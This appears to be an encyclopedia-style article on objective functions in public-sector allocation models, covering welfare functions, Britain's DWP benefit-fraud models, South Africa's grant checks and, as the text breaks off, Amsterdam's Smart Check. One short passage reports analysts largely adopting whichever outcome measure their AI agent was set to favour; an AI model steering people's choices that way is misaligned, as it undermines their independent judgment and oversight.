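# Objective functions for welfare allocation in public-sector machine learning

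## What it means to give an allocation model an objective

An objective function is the quantity that a model or an allocation rule is designed to maximise or minimise. A public agency needs one whenever it uses a model to ration things such as training places, cash grants or investigators' time. Such models are common. Schools use them to look for pupils who may drop out, and hospitals use them to look for patients who need extra care. By 2019, more than 60% of the US population lived in places where a risk score informed decisions about criminal defendants, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

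The standard objective in machine learning is predictive accuracy. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks states of society by how well off people are in them, has studied a different objective for more than a century. Its main tool is the social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one score for comparing allocations. An agency that builds a ranking model has to choose between these objectives or combine them, and often does so without noticing.

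### From policy aim to decision

Suppose that a health system wants to give extra nursing support to the patients who need it most. To train a model, somebody has to pick a target variable (or label), a recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and the records may not include need itself. Widely used American tools predicted future health costs as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the agency cares about. As Zhang and Coston (2026) recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the scores matched actual costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Liu and colleagues resist calling this a beginner's mistake, because hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers and cost is the measure they have.

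People seldom discuss the choice of target as a choice about whom to favour. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team working on car loans. The team kept renegotiating what its problem was, but rarely with explicit questions of value in mind. The paper also gives an example closer to public provision. Some US universities award financial aid where it will bring in the most tuition. Instead of giving one needy student a $20,000 scholarship, they give four smaller ones to richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Predicting more accurately how students respond to price would only make these universities better at using aid to raise tuition revenue.

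Governments make the same translation at national scale. Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, uses administrative data to classify each household's poverty, and that classification determines whether the household can get support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises the case study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it counts as deserving.

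An allocation model's target should specify the intervention as well as the outcome. Staff on a child-welfare hotline, for example, want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they take no action on a call. Their records include both children the agency left alone and children it investigated and helped. A model trained on all these records will give low risk scores to children who did well because they were helped, and an agency that trusts those scores will stop helping such children. Zhang and Coston write the intended target as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for people with features X, and distinguish it from E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the agency's past decisions. One remedy is to train only on people who got no help, which works if the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and if some people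 with each combination of features went without help.

Analysts now hand part of this choice to large language models. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write risk-prediction code. With no hint in the prompt, the five newest models aimed at the intended target in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. The other six never did. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%, so the models could do the statistics once someone had stated the aim. Analysts may not catch the omission. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

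Once it has a target, the model gives each person a score. The score can measure need, meaning how badly off a person would be without help, or gain, meaning the difference help makes. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an agency targets need when it serves people with a high E[Y(0) | X], where Y is a bad outcome, and targets gain when it ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y is a good one. Guidance on supervised release, which lets defendants await trial at home under conditions such as electronic monitoring or meetings with a counsellor, supports both approaches. One document sets a standard based on results, calling for the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably get people to court and keep the community safe. Another prioritizes need by directing limited resources to the people least likely to succeed.

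Then someone sets a threshold, the score above which a person gets attention. It may be set by capacity, the share of people the agency can help or check. Otherwise it depends on how bad the agency thinks a false alarm is compared with a missed case. The reasoning behind a threshold is sometimes lost. For example, a decision table for the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, circulates widely in the United States, but Liu and colleagues remark that the origin of its thresholds is unclear.

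How to act on a high score is another separate choice. Given the same predicted risk of missing a court date, one judge can detain a defendant and another can order supervised release with social services. Staff may also disregard the model. In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the most effective employment programme for each job seeker.

### The allocation problem

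Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, put the general problem in one line. Choose a rule π so as to

maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α.

Here x is what the agency knows about a person, and π(x) is the probability that a person with those features gets the service. E is the average over the population. The letter y stands for the outcome that matters, such as household consumption or months without work, and the utility function u gives the value of serving or not serving someone with that outcome. The capacity α is the largest share of people the rule may serve, so if α is 0.05, the rule may serve at most 5% of people.

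The objective depends on both y and u. An agency that wants to reach poor households can let y be consumption, and let u equal 1 for each household it serves below the poverty line and 0 otherwise. The best rule is then to estimate each household's probability of being poor and serve those with the highest probabilities until the places run out. Even this simple u involves policy choices, because it counts a household just under the line as much as a destitute one and gives no weight to a household just above it. An agency that cares about how much its help improves outcomes has a harder problem, because y must include each person's outcome both with and without help, and the records show at most one of these.

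Capacity is partly a choice, because it is a budget that somebody set, divided by the cost per person. Liu and colleagues point out that more resources might serve the policy goal better than any change in who gets the limited ones. Optimising with α fixed means taking that scarcity as given.

How much can hang on u became clear when Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash transfer programme with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households from 2015. Their planner could spend money on transfers of $100 per household or on short poverty surveys at $13 each (both adjusted for local prices). With the poverty-line objective, a programme that had surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% of them was already dividing its money well, and as the budget grew, surveys and transfers should have grown together. The researchers then swapped in a standard utility function from development economics,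 constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which values a transfer b to a household with consumption w at

[(w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ).

A larger ρ gives transfers to poorer households more weight relative to transfers to richer ones. Setting ρ = 3, with the same households and prices, reversed the advice. The programme should now move money from transfers to surveys and spend much of any initial budget on data. According to the paper, analysts often choose ρ "somewhat arbitrarily in practice".

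### Social welfare functions

The allocation formula averages u over people, and averaging implies a view about how well-being should be distributed. The plain sum, W = u₁ + … + uₙ, ranks outcomes by total well-being. It expresses utilitarianism, in which a unit of well-being counts the same whoever gets it. A weighted sum multiplies each person's term by a welfare weight, which sets how much a unit of benefit to that person counts relative to the same unit for others. The weights can favour people on low incomes, a region, or a group that past policy has harmed, so the ethical view behind a weighted sum depends on the planner's reasons for the weights.

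A concave function adds up g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has little. This is the usual way to formalise prioritarianism, Derek Parfit's view that benefits matter more the worse off the people receiving them are in absolute terms. Maximin, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ), depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. Its refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on up. Economists link maximin with John Rawls a little loosely, because his own principle applies to primary goods (such as rights, opportunities and income) and not to utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes.

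Several of these functions are special cases of the weighted power mean used in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026). A single parameter, q, sets its inequality aversion, or how strongly it favours benefits to people who are worse off. The function is the utilitarian average at q = 1, becomes a product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, at q = 0, and approaches maximin as q falls towards minus infinity. (With equal weights, the ρ of the Ethiopian study corresponds to 1 − q.) The paper also describes a Gini family, which covers the same range by weighting utilities by rank, with the largest weight on the lowest utility.

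A planner may choose a concave objective, such as the sum of the logarithms of people's consumption, for either of two reasons. The planner may believe that the poor have a stronger moral claim, or may be a strict utilitarian who thinks that money does less for people the more of it they have. The formula is the same in both cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the utilitarian's curve reflects an empirical fact about money rather than an aversion to inequality. Evidence about how people use extra income could change the utilitarian's mind about the curve, but it would not affect the claim that the poor morally deserve priority.

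### Five people and two places

Five people apply for a service that has two places. The agency knows exactly how much each of them will consume without the service and how much more they would consume with it.

| Person | Consumption without help | Gain from help | Gain in log consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 50 | 35 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 0.37 |
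| 5 | 120 | 10 | 0.08 |

If the agency ranks by need, it serves persons 1 and 2 and adds 25 units of consumption in total. If it ranks by raw gain, it serves persons 3 and 4 and adds 75. If it ranks by gain in log consumption, it serves persons 2 and 3 and adds 55. The predictions are perfect in all three cases and only the objective differs, so improving the model could not determine which pair is right.

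Maximizing the plain sum of consumption means ranking people by raw gain, and maximizing the sum of logs (or, equivalently, Nash welfare) means ranking them by gain in logs. Under maximin, one place must go to person 1, whose consumption rises from 20 to 25, and the other can go to anyone, because 25 remains the lowest figure whoever gets it. Under leximin, the other place goes to person 2, which matches the ranking by need. With a poverty line at 60, persons 1, 2 and 3 are all poor, and any two of them are an equally good choice under the poverty-line objective. Welfare weights can produce yet another allocation. If persons 1 and 2 live in a rural district whose residents count double, the weighted gains for persons 1 to 5 are 10, 40, 35, 40 and 10, and the places go to persons 2 and 4.

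The CRRA function produces each of the three main answers in turn as ρ rises. It selects persons 3 and 4 when ρ is below about 0.7, persons 2 and 3 when ρ is between about 0.7 and 1.8, and persons 1 and 2 when ρ is higher. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give 2 to 4 as the standard range for ρ, and any value in that range would give the same selection here as allocating by need. The logarithm, a common choice in applied work, corresponds to ρ = 1, which is outside that range.

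All these rules have to compare one person's well-being with another's. If each person's utility had meaning only on a private scale, with no shared unit or zero, an analyst could multiply person 1's numbers by 100 without altering any fact, and the plain sum would then favour person 1. The log ranking would not change, because it compares proportional gains. But the analyst could equally add 100 to person 3's numbers, and the log ranking would then drop person 3 in favour of person 4. A ranking that must stay the same however an analyst rescales and shifts each person's numbers cannot trade one person off against another. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out the theorem, a variant of Kenneth Arrow's. If a change that benefits everyone must count as an improvement, and small changes in utility must never make the social ranking jump, then without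 comparisons between people the only possible rules follow one fixed individual's utility and ignore everyone else's.

Different rules need different comparisons between people. Maximin and leximin require knowing only who is worse off than whom, while the plain sum requires knowing whose gain is larger. Concave functions of the power or logarithmic kind also need a meaningful zero, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agency's survey had left out public services worth 100 units to each of the five people. Adding 100 to everyone's consumption doesn't change the rankings by need and by raw gain, but the log ranking now puts persons 3 and 4 on top. Measuring benefits in money still involves comparing people. Cost-benefit analysis often adds up what people would pay for a change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such criteria tend to favour the rich, who can pay more.

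### Accuracy as a welfare function

An agency whose staff have never heard of Nash or Rawls still has a welfare function if it trains a classifier for accuracy. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as

E[w(x) · u(x, y; π)],

where w(x) is the weight that the planner gives to a person and u is what that person gets from the policy π. The usual objective in classification is E[1{y = h(x)}], the share of people for whom the prediction h(x) matches the label y. This is the welfare formula with particular values filled in. Everyone's weight is 1, and everyone's utility is 1 if the model is right about them and 0 if it is wrong. Correct predictions are then the scarce good, and training decides who gets them. If being right matters more for some people than for others, the planner can multiply each term by a value v, and the best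 model may become a different one.

The algebra is sound and would hold for any average, but it is a poor account of welfare in much public-sector work. A claimant whom a model correctly flags for an overpayment doesn't benefit from the model being correct. Accuracy also counts a needless investigation and a missed overpayment as equally bad, which few agencies would defend. It does follow from the argument that choosing accuracy as the objective is not neutral. Even then, the agency still has to choose what to predict. Among the five applicants, one classifier for "consumption below 40" and another for "gain above 30" can both be right about everyone and still select entirely different people for the places.

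Rosenfeld and Xu argue for an explicit welfare objective using the example of a school that has money to help some pupils pass a leaving exam. The school trains a model on past participants to predict for whom the aid will work. Maximising accuracy takes no account of how the benefits are spread across pupils or how much passing is worth to each. Some of the chosen pupils will not turn up, leaving places empty, and when places are short, pupils will compete to look suitable. A welfare objective, they argue, would bring these matters into the design and give policymakers weights to set. They concede the standard criticisms that the weights are subjective, that someone has to measure and compare utilities, and that the approach presupposes a central planner. They also leave causal effects largely for later work, which is a serious gap for public services because whether help makes any difference,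 and to whom, is often what an agency knows least about.

An objective can be written down without anyone having chosen it on ethical grounds. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study how to distribute aid under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can barely affect what an algorithm reveals. They maximise the sum of welfare, and acknowledge that this gives the same score to a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as to one where everybody has 0.5. Nash welfare and maximin would score those worlds differently, but under either of them one person with zero welfare makes the whole score zero, and that sensitivity to one individual makes them hard to handle under differential privacy. The sum therefore became the starting point because it was tractable. Their model also assumes that help adds the same fixed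 amount to everyone's welfare, up to a ceiling, so nobody is both worse off and harder to help, as person 1 is. This assumption is reasonable in a first theoretical treatment, but it hides part of the drawback of using the sum. An agency that used the algorithm would also be adopting its ethical assumptions.

Agencies that want a more deliberate objective have three kinds of remedy. A welfare metric defines u explicitly, in consumption, years of life or some other unit, with weights if the planner wants them. A fairness constraint keeps the existing objective but restricts the rules π that the agency may use, by requiring some statistic, such as the share of people whom a model wrongly flags, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Rosenfeld and Xu object that constraints can equalise benefits but cannot express how large the benefits should be. An agency that helps no one, for example,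 fully satisfies a demand for equal benefits. A value framework builds u or its weights from what people, who may be recipients, staff or the general public, say they would choose. This still requires a comparison between persons, because someone has to decide how much each respondent's answer counts.

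## Benefit checks in Britain and South Africa: counting money wrongly paid

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid out £290.8 billion in benefits in Great Britain in 2024–25. It estimates that £9.5 billion of this was overpaid because of fraud, claimants' mistakes or its own mistakes. About two-thirds of the overpaid money was Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. These figures come from *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. The auditor also found that DWP judges its work against fraud and error mainly by the money it saves. A savings target and a limited number of staff to do the checks together amount to an objective function, even if nobody has written one down.

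### The advances model

People who claim Universal Credit usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the full amount of that payment. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, were made in the roughly 18 months after applications moved online. Since May 2022, DWP has used a machine learning model to screen requests for advances.

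DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that uses the details of a live claim to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. It was trained on the characteristics and recorded outcomes of past requests. High-probability requests go directly to a DWP employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines each request. The same employee also receives a control group of other requests, and does not know the risk rating or that a model made the referral. A claimant who is refused can ask again or appeal, and DWP decides separately whether they qualify for Universal Credit.

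DWP does not disclose the model's training data or how widely it uses the model, because it says publishing them could help fraudsters. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal documents, the model scores almost a million requests a year.

The target variable is an imperfect measure of fraud because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses the advance. This includes cases where an honest claimant cannot prove their circumstances, and a later version of the model may learn from these refusals to flag similar people.

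The direct savings are small. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). That is at most about £700 per rejection. The scheme lent £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. DWP estimates all fraud on advances at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that they are weak evidence of a fall, and Schofield credited most of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole. When Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, DWP did not clarify.

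### Who gets flagged

In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment of the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers the year to March 2025. That period came before the retraining that DWP promised in the assessment, and before the effectiveness assessment that went to MPs with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July 2026. For each group, DWP calculated how often the model flagged requests and how often staff refused the flagged requests, then divided each rate by that of a reference group.

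| Group | Reference group | Flagged by the model | Flag upheld by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as the reference group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

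DWP considers a result good if the two ratios are consistent. They were not consistent for claimants aged 55 to 65. The model flagged this group almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be right. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it expected for the older groups, but still judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep.

The test is lenient, though. DWP classed the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1, but a flag on a couple's request was only a quarter as likely to be upheld as a flag on a single person's. That shortfall was bigger than the one for people aged 55 to 65. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as reliable as flags on UK nationals, but the model flagged non-UK nationals' requests more than twice as often, so the share flagged without good cause was also more than twice as high.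 Amsterdam had to face the question of whether an agency should equalise the reliability of its flags or the burden of its mistakes in its Smart Check pilot.

A model can produce such a gap without using nationality, because other details of a claim can vary with nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the matter and closed it without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP had shown the IMA classified material and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, which is compatible with the ratio of 2.27.

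DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs, quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

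The published ratios also don't show how many honest people the model stops. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample at finding fraud, but outsiders can't tell what share of the requests in that sample were fraudulent. If the share was 5%, 14.5% of the model's flags would be right and the rest would fall on legitimate claimants. If it was 20%, 58% of the flags would be right.

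### Targeted Case Reviews

DWP's Targeted Case Review, a much larger operation, checks Universal Credit claims that are already being paid. It began in February 2022 with seven staff. By early 2025 it was using thousands of DWP employees and about 2,600 contractor staff. The first four columns below come from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and the last is savings divided by reviews.

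| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Estimated savings | Savings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | £37 million | £1,530 |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | £230 million | £1,140 |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | £901 million | £980 |

The yield per review fell by about a third as the programme grew. An agency that reviews its most suspicious claims first should expect this, although inexperienced reviewers could have the same effect.

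When a reviewer finds an error, DWP counts as a "saving" the past overpayment plus an estimate of what it would have gone on overpaying, which is the monthly error multiplied by an assumed duration. Of the £1,168 million saved over the three years, only £581 million falls within those years. The rest is money that DWP expects not to pay out later.

The assumed duration can affect which claims look most worth reviewing. Take one claim with a £2,000 error that has already ended and another with a continuing error of £150 a month. If DWP assumed that errors last 12 more months, the second would be worth £1,800 and would rank below the first. If it assumed 18 months, the second would be worth £2,700 and would rank above it. (These durations are invented.)

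Machine learning is now entering this programme too. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model that helps to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a ministerial answer from four weeks earlier, on 22 October, that seems to conflict with this. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures.

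Both statements can be true. DWP maintains that claim reviews "are not fraud investigations", and a flagged advance goes to a caseworker rather than an investigator, but the distinction is small. According to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice organisation, a review may find overpayment, underpayment or fraud. In its fairness assessment, DWP describes the advances that staff refuse as "confirmed to be fraudulent". A claimant flagged by a model faces the same questions and the same risk to their income whatever DWP calls the process. The advances model was already in use, so DWP could have supplied at least the age ratios it had published a year earlier.

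### The objective behind the savings target

DWP can review only so many claims, say K of them. If it wants to save as much as possible, it should choose the K claims with the highest expected value of

S = past overpayment + (monthly overpayment × assumed duration).

With K fixed, this is the same as maximising the overpayment found per review. The formula is reconstructed from how DWP measures success, and staff may weigh other things when they choose claims.

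This objective differs from accuracy because a programme that looks for large errors can have a modest hit rate and still save more money. In 2024–25 the reviews found errors in 20% of claims, below the 24% that DWP had expected and the 24% it found in a random sample of claims for its annual statistics. The lower hit rate does not necessarily mean that the targeting is worse than chance. The National Audit Office reports DWP's caution that the review and sample figures are hard to compare, because the sample counts any error above 10p while the reviews look for errors of higher value.

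The advances model makes the opposite simplification by estimating only the probability of fraud, not the amount at stake. A request for £300 with a 30% chance of fraud has an expected loss of £90, while a request for £900 with a 15% chance has an expected loss of £135. Ranking by probability puts the £300 request first, even though the expected savings are larger for the £900 request.

DWP has good reasons to care about savings. Auditors have qualified its accounts for 37 years running because of fraud and error. The government is giving it £6.7 billion between 2020–21 and 2028–29 to tackle both, on the understanding that this will reduce benefit spending. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called its target for the overpayment rate unambitious, according to Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026). An auditor can also check a figure in pounds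 more easily than a claim about well-being.

Targeted checks can be easier on claimants than the alternatives. DWP used to make everyone attend an appointment before it paid an advance, and a model that picks out the riskiest requests spares most people the appointment. Early checks can also prevent debt, because claimants generally have to repay overpayments. Civil Service World's *DWP taskforce hits £1bn savings milestone by spotting overpayments* lists preventing debt as one purpose of the reviews.

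Checks may also help by deterring fraudsters from applying, who would not appear among the 7,000 rejected advances. The size of this effect is unknown, partly because DWP does not run random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Checks can also deter honest claimants, who may be just as afraid of a review.

DWP says its strongest safeguard is that a person always makes the final decision. Hiding the risk rating from that person is sensible because it stops them from simply deferring to the model. This protects the decision to pay but doesn't affect who has to go through a check. DWP calls the delay from checks minimal. The median was one day for flagged advances that staff approved, compared with zero for requests that no control had flagged. Up to half of the claimants with approved flagged advances may have waited longer than a day, and the figure excludes honest people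 whose requests staff refused.

### What the savings figure leaves out

DWP also underpaid claimants by £4.9 billion in 2024–25, up from £4.2 billion the year before, according to Beyond the Vote, a website that follows parliamentary inquiries. Mistakes by officials account for £1.2 billion of the 2024–25 total. The rest appears to be what DWP calls unfulfilled eligibility, money that claimants missed because they had not told the department about something that would have raised their award. Reviewers correct the underpayments they find, and these count towards the hit rate but not towards savings, which DWP calculates from overpayments alone. The National Audit Office also left underpayments out of its 2025 audit.

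Being reviewed can be a serious burden in itself. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that DWP repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) carried out 22 interviews with reviewed claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Neither the single case nor the interviews can show how common such harm is. Some entitled people may also give up a claim, or never make one, because they dread the checks. DWP's estimates of fraud and error start from claims in payment, so they leave these people out.

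The savings objective also gives the claimant's loss a weight of zero. When DWP recovers £1,000 from a claimant, taxpayers gain £1,000 and the claimant loses the same amount, but the savings figure counts the full £1,000 as a gain. A plain sum of everyone's consumption would fall only by the cost of the review. A function that favours poorer people would usually show a loss, unless the government spent the money on people who were even worse off.

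A savings figure gives a recovered pound the same weight whatever caused the overpayment. That weight is easy to defend when someone lied to get the money, harder when a claimant made an honest mistake and has already spent the money on rent, and harder still when DWP made the mistake. Official error caused £1.0 billion of overpayments in 2024–25.

### An objective with the missing costs

A fuller objective would give each possible review the value

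V = O + w(U − L) − H − C.

O is the overpayment DWP expects to find, as before, and U is the underpayment it expects to find and correct. L is the benefit an entitled claimant can expect to lose because of the review, for example by missing a deadline for documents or giving up the claim. H is a monetary value for distress and delay, and C is the cost of staff time. The welfare weight w sets how much a pound owed to a claimant counts relative to a pound saved for the taxpayer.

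Suppose DWP has time to review two of the five claims below. The figures are invented, but the average for O is £1,040, close to the £1,016 the real programme saved per review over its first three years. The last two columns leave out C, which is the same for every claim.

| Claim | O | U | L | H | V with w = 1 | V with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: self-employed, irregular earnings | £1,500 | £100 | £50 | £100 | £1,450 | £1,500 |
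| B: severe depression, second review in a year | £1,400 | £50 | £400 | £600 | £450 | £100 |
| C: possible undeclared savings | £1,200 | £0 | £50 | £100 | £1,050 | £1,000 |
| D: carer who may be missing an extra payment | £300 | £1,200 | £50 | £100 | £1,350 | £2,500 |
| E: lone parent who has just moved | £800 | £300 | £100 | £150 | £850 | £1,050 |

If DWP ranks by savings, it reviews A and B, and D comes last. With the fuller objective and w = 1, it reviews A and D, and B comes last. Doubling w puts D first. If there were room for a third review, it would also move E ahead of C.

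The formula can also show that a claim is not worth reviewing. The Public Accounts Committee found that DWP plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the reviews, or about £325–430 each if it does as many as in 2024–25. With w = 2, reviewing B would be worth only £100 before staff costs, so DWP should not do it even if it had spare staff.

Much of the change in the ranking does not depend on the £600 for distress, which is a made-up figure. If B's figures for H and L were as low as A's, reviewing B would be worth £1,300 with w = 1, and D would still rank slightly higher because of the underpayment. DWP already has some of the data it would need to predict underpayments, since it checks a random sample of claims every year to estimate both overpayments and underpayments. Past reviews are a less reliable guide, because staff chose those claims for a reason. Estimating distress and abandoned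 claims would need new research, such as a follow-up survey of people whose claims had been reviewed.

A harder problem is that, however high w is, the formula lets a large enough saving outweigh the loss to someone who was entitled to the money. British law requires DWP to pay claimants on time and in full, and an underpayment breaks the rules just as an overpayment does. The law does not treat savings and claimants' losses as interchangeable. Litigation in South Africa has tested what such an entitlement means when automated checks turn people away.

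### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for adults of working age with little or no income. It paid R350 a month at first and R370 from April 2024, about US$20. Millions of people receive it. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks them automatically against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records. It also asks the banks whether more than R624 came into the applicant's account that month. If so, the system treats the applicant as having too much income and refuses that month's grant.

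The system uses rule-based matching, not machine learning. It compares a figure with a threshold and checks for names on lists, so an applicant can in principle know exactly why it refused them.

The rule is precise, but it uses money entering a bank account as a proxy for income. A woman with no earnings might receive R700 from her brother for a funeral, or let a neighbour without a bank account use hers to receive wages. If this brings more than R624 into her account, she loses that month's grant although she is as poor as before. Out-of-date databases can cause similar mistakes, for example by listing someone as employed after they have lost their job. A better predictive model would not solve the problem, because the rule counts the wrong things as income.

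The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria, arguing that they shut out millions of people who were poor enough to qualify. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled in their favour. The case was based on section 27 of the Constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to social security, including social assistance for people who cannot support themselves and their dependants.

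The judge found fault with several parts of the system. Accepting applications only online excluded people without a smartphone, data or the skills to use them. The definitions of income and financial support were too broad because they included occasional gifts and other money that a person could not rely on. The bank and database checks could disqualify eligible people, and an applicant who appealed could not submit new evidence that the check was wrong. The court also objected that the government had let inflation erode the value of the grant and the income threshold, and ordered it to plan for increases.

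The government's position resembles DWP's. It had a fixed budget, a scheme set up in an emergency, and far more applicants than staff could interview. Online applications and automatic checks let it pay millions of people quickly, and they prevented some payments to people with jobs or other grants. Section 27 of the Constitution also requires the state to realise the right progressively and "within its available resources". The minister and SASSA sought leave to appeal in early 2025. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends a court's orders until the appeal process is over, so the ruling did not immediately oblige SASSA to change its checks.

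### Entitlement as a limit on optimisation

If one month's bank check stopped payments of R370 each to 1,000 people who do not qualify and 200 who do, the agency would withhold R370,000 correctly and R74,000 wrongly. A simple savings figure would count the full R444,000, so the wrongful refusals would make the check look more successful. An objective with a welfare weight would instead subtract the R74,000, multiplied by that weight, from the R370,000. The check would still show a net benefit as long as a rand wrongly withheld counted for less than five times a rand wrongly paid.

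Each of the 200 people is entitled to R370 however much the check saves on the other 1,000, so the agency cannot trade their payments against those savings by choosing a weight. In optimisation terms, the entitlement is a constraint. The agency may save as much as it can, provided that it pays everyone who qualifies.

Taken literally, this constraint would rule out every check, because every eligibility test is sometimes wrong. A workable version would limit the rate of exclusion errors and require the agency to correct them. The need for correction helps to explain why the ban on new evidence mattered in the South African case. If the woman with the funeral money can show where it came from, the bank check only delays her grant, but if she isn't allowed to, the check becomes the legal test of whether she is poor.

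A constraint of this kind leaves an agency plenty of room to optimise. DWP can send its reviewers wherever they will find the most overpayment, as long as the people they review end up with the right amount. The law on entitlement does not set the order of reviews. It also does not quantify the stress of a review that ends with no change to the award, so the objective still needs to account for that stress.

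A legislature can also stay within a budget by narrowing the entitlement itself. If it cannot afford a grant for everyone with an income below R624 a month, it can propose a lower threshold, defend it in public and, in South Africa, justify it to a court. When an agency meets the same budget through faulty matches, nobody has voted for the cut, and the grant is lost by people whose bank records happen to look wrong, who may be poorer than others who keep it.

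## Amsterdam's welfare applications: equal shares of wrongful suspicion

DWP published fairness figures for its advances model three years after it began using the model. Amsterdam's welfare department, by contrast, chose a mathematical definition of fairness for its model and corrected the model before letting it affect anyone. The model, called Smart Check, was built to pick out applications for investigation. The city also gave journalists several versions of it and ran the journalists' tests on its own records. Such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the AI systems that employment and welfare services use.

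The two fullest accounts come from the same investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun for MIT Technology Review, focuses on the people involved.

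Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud over six years, after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How Smart Check worked

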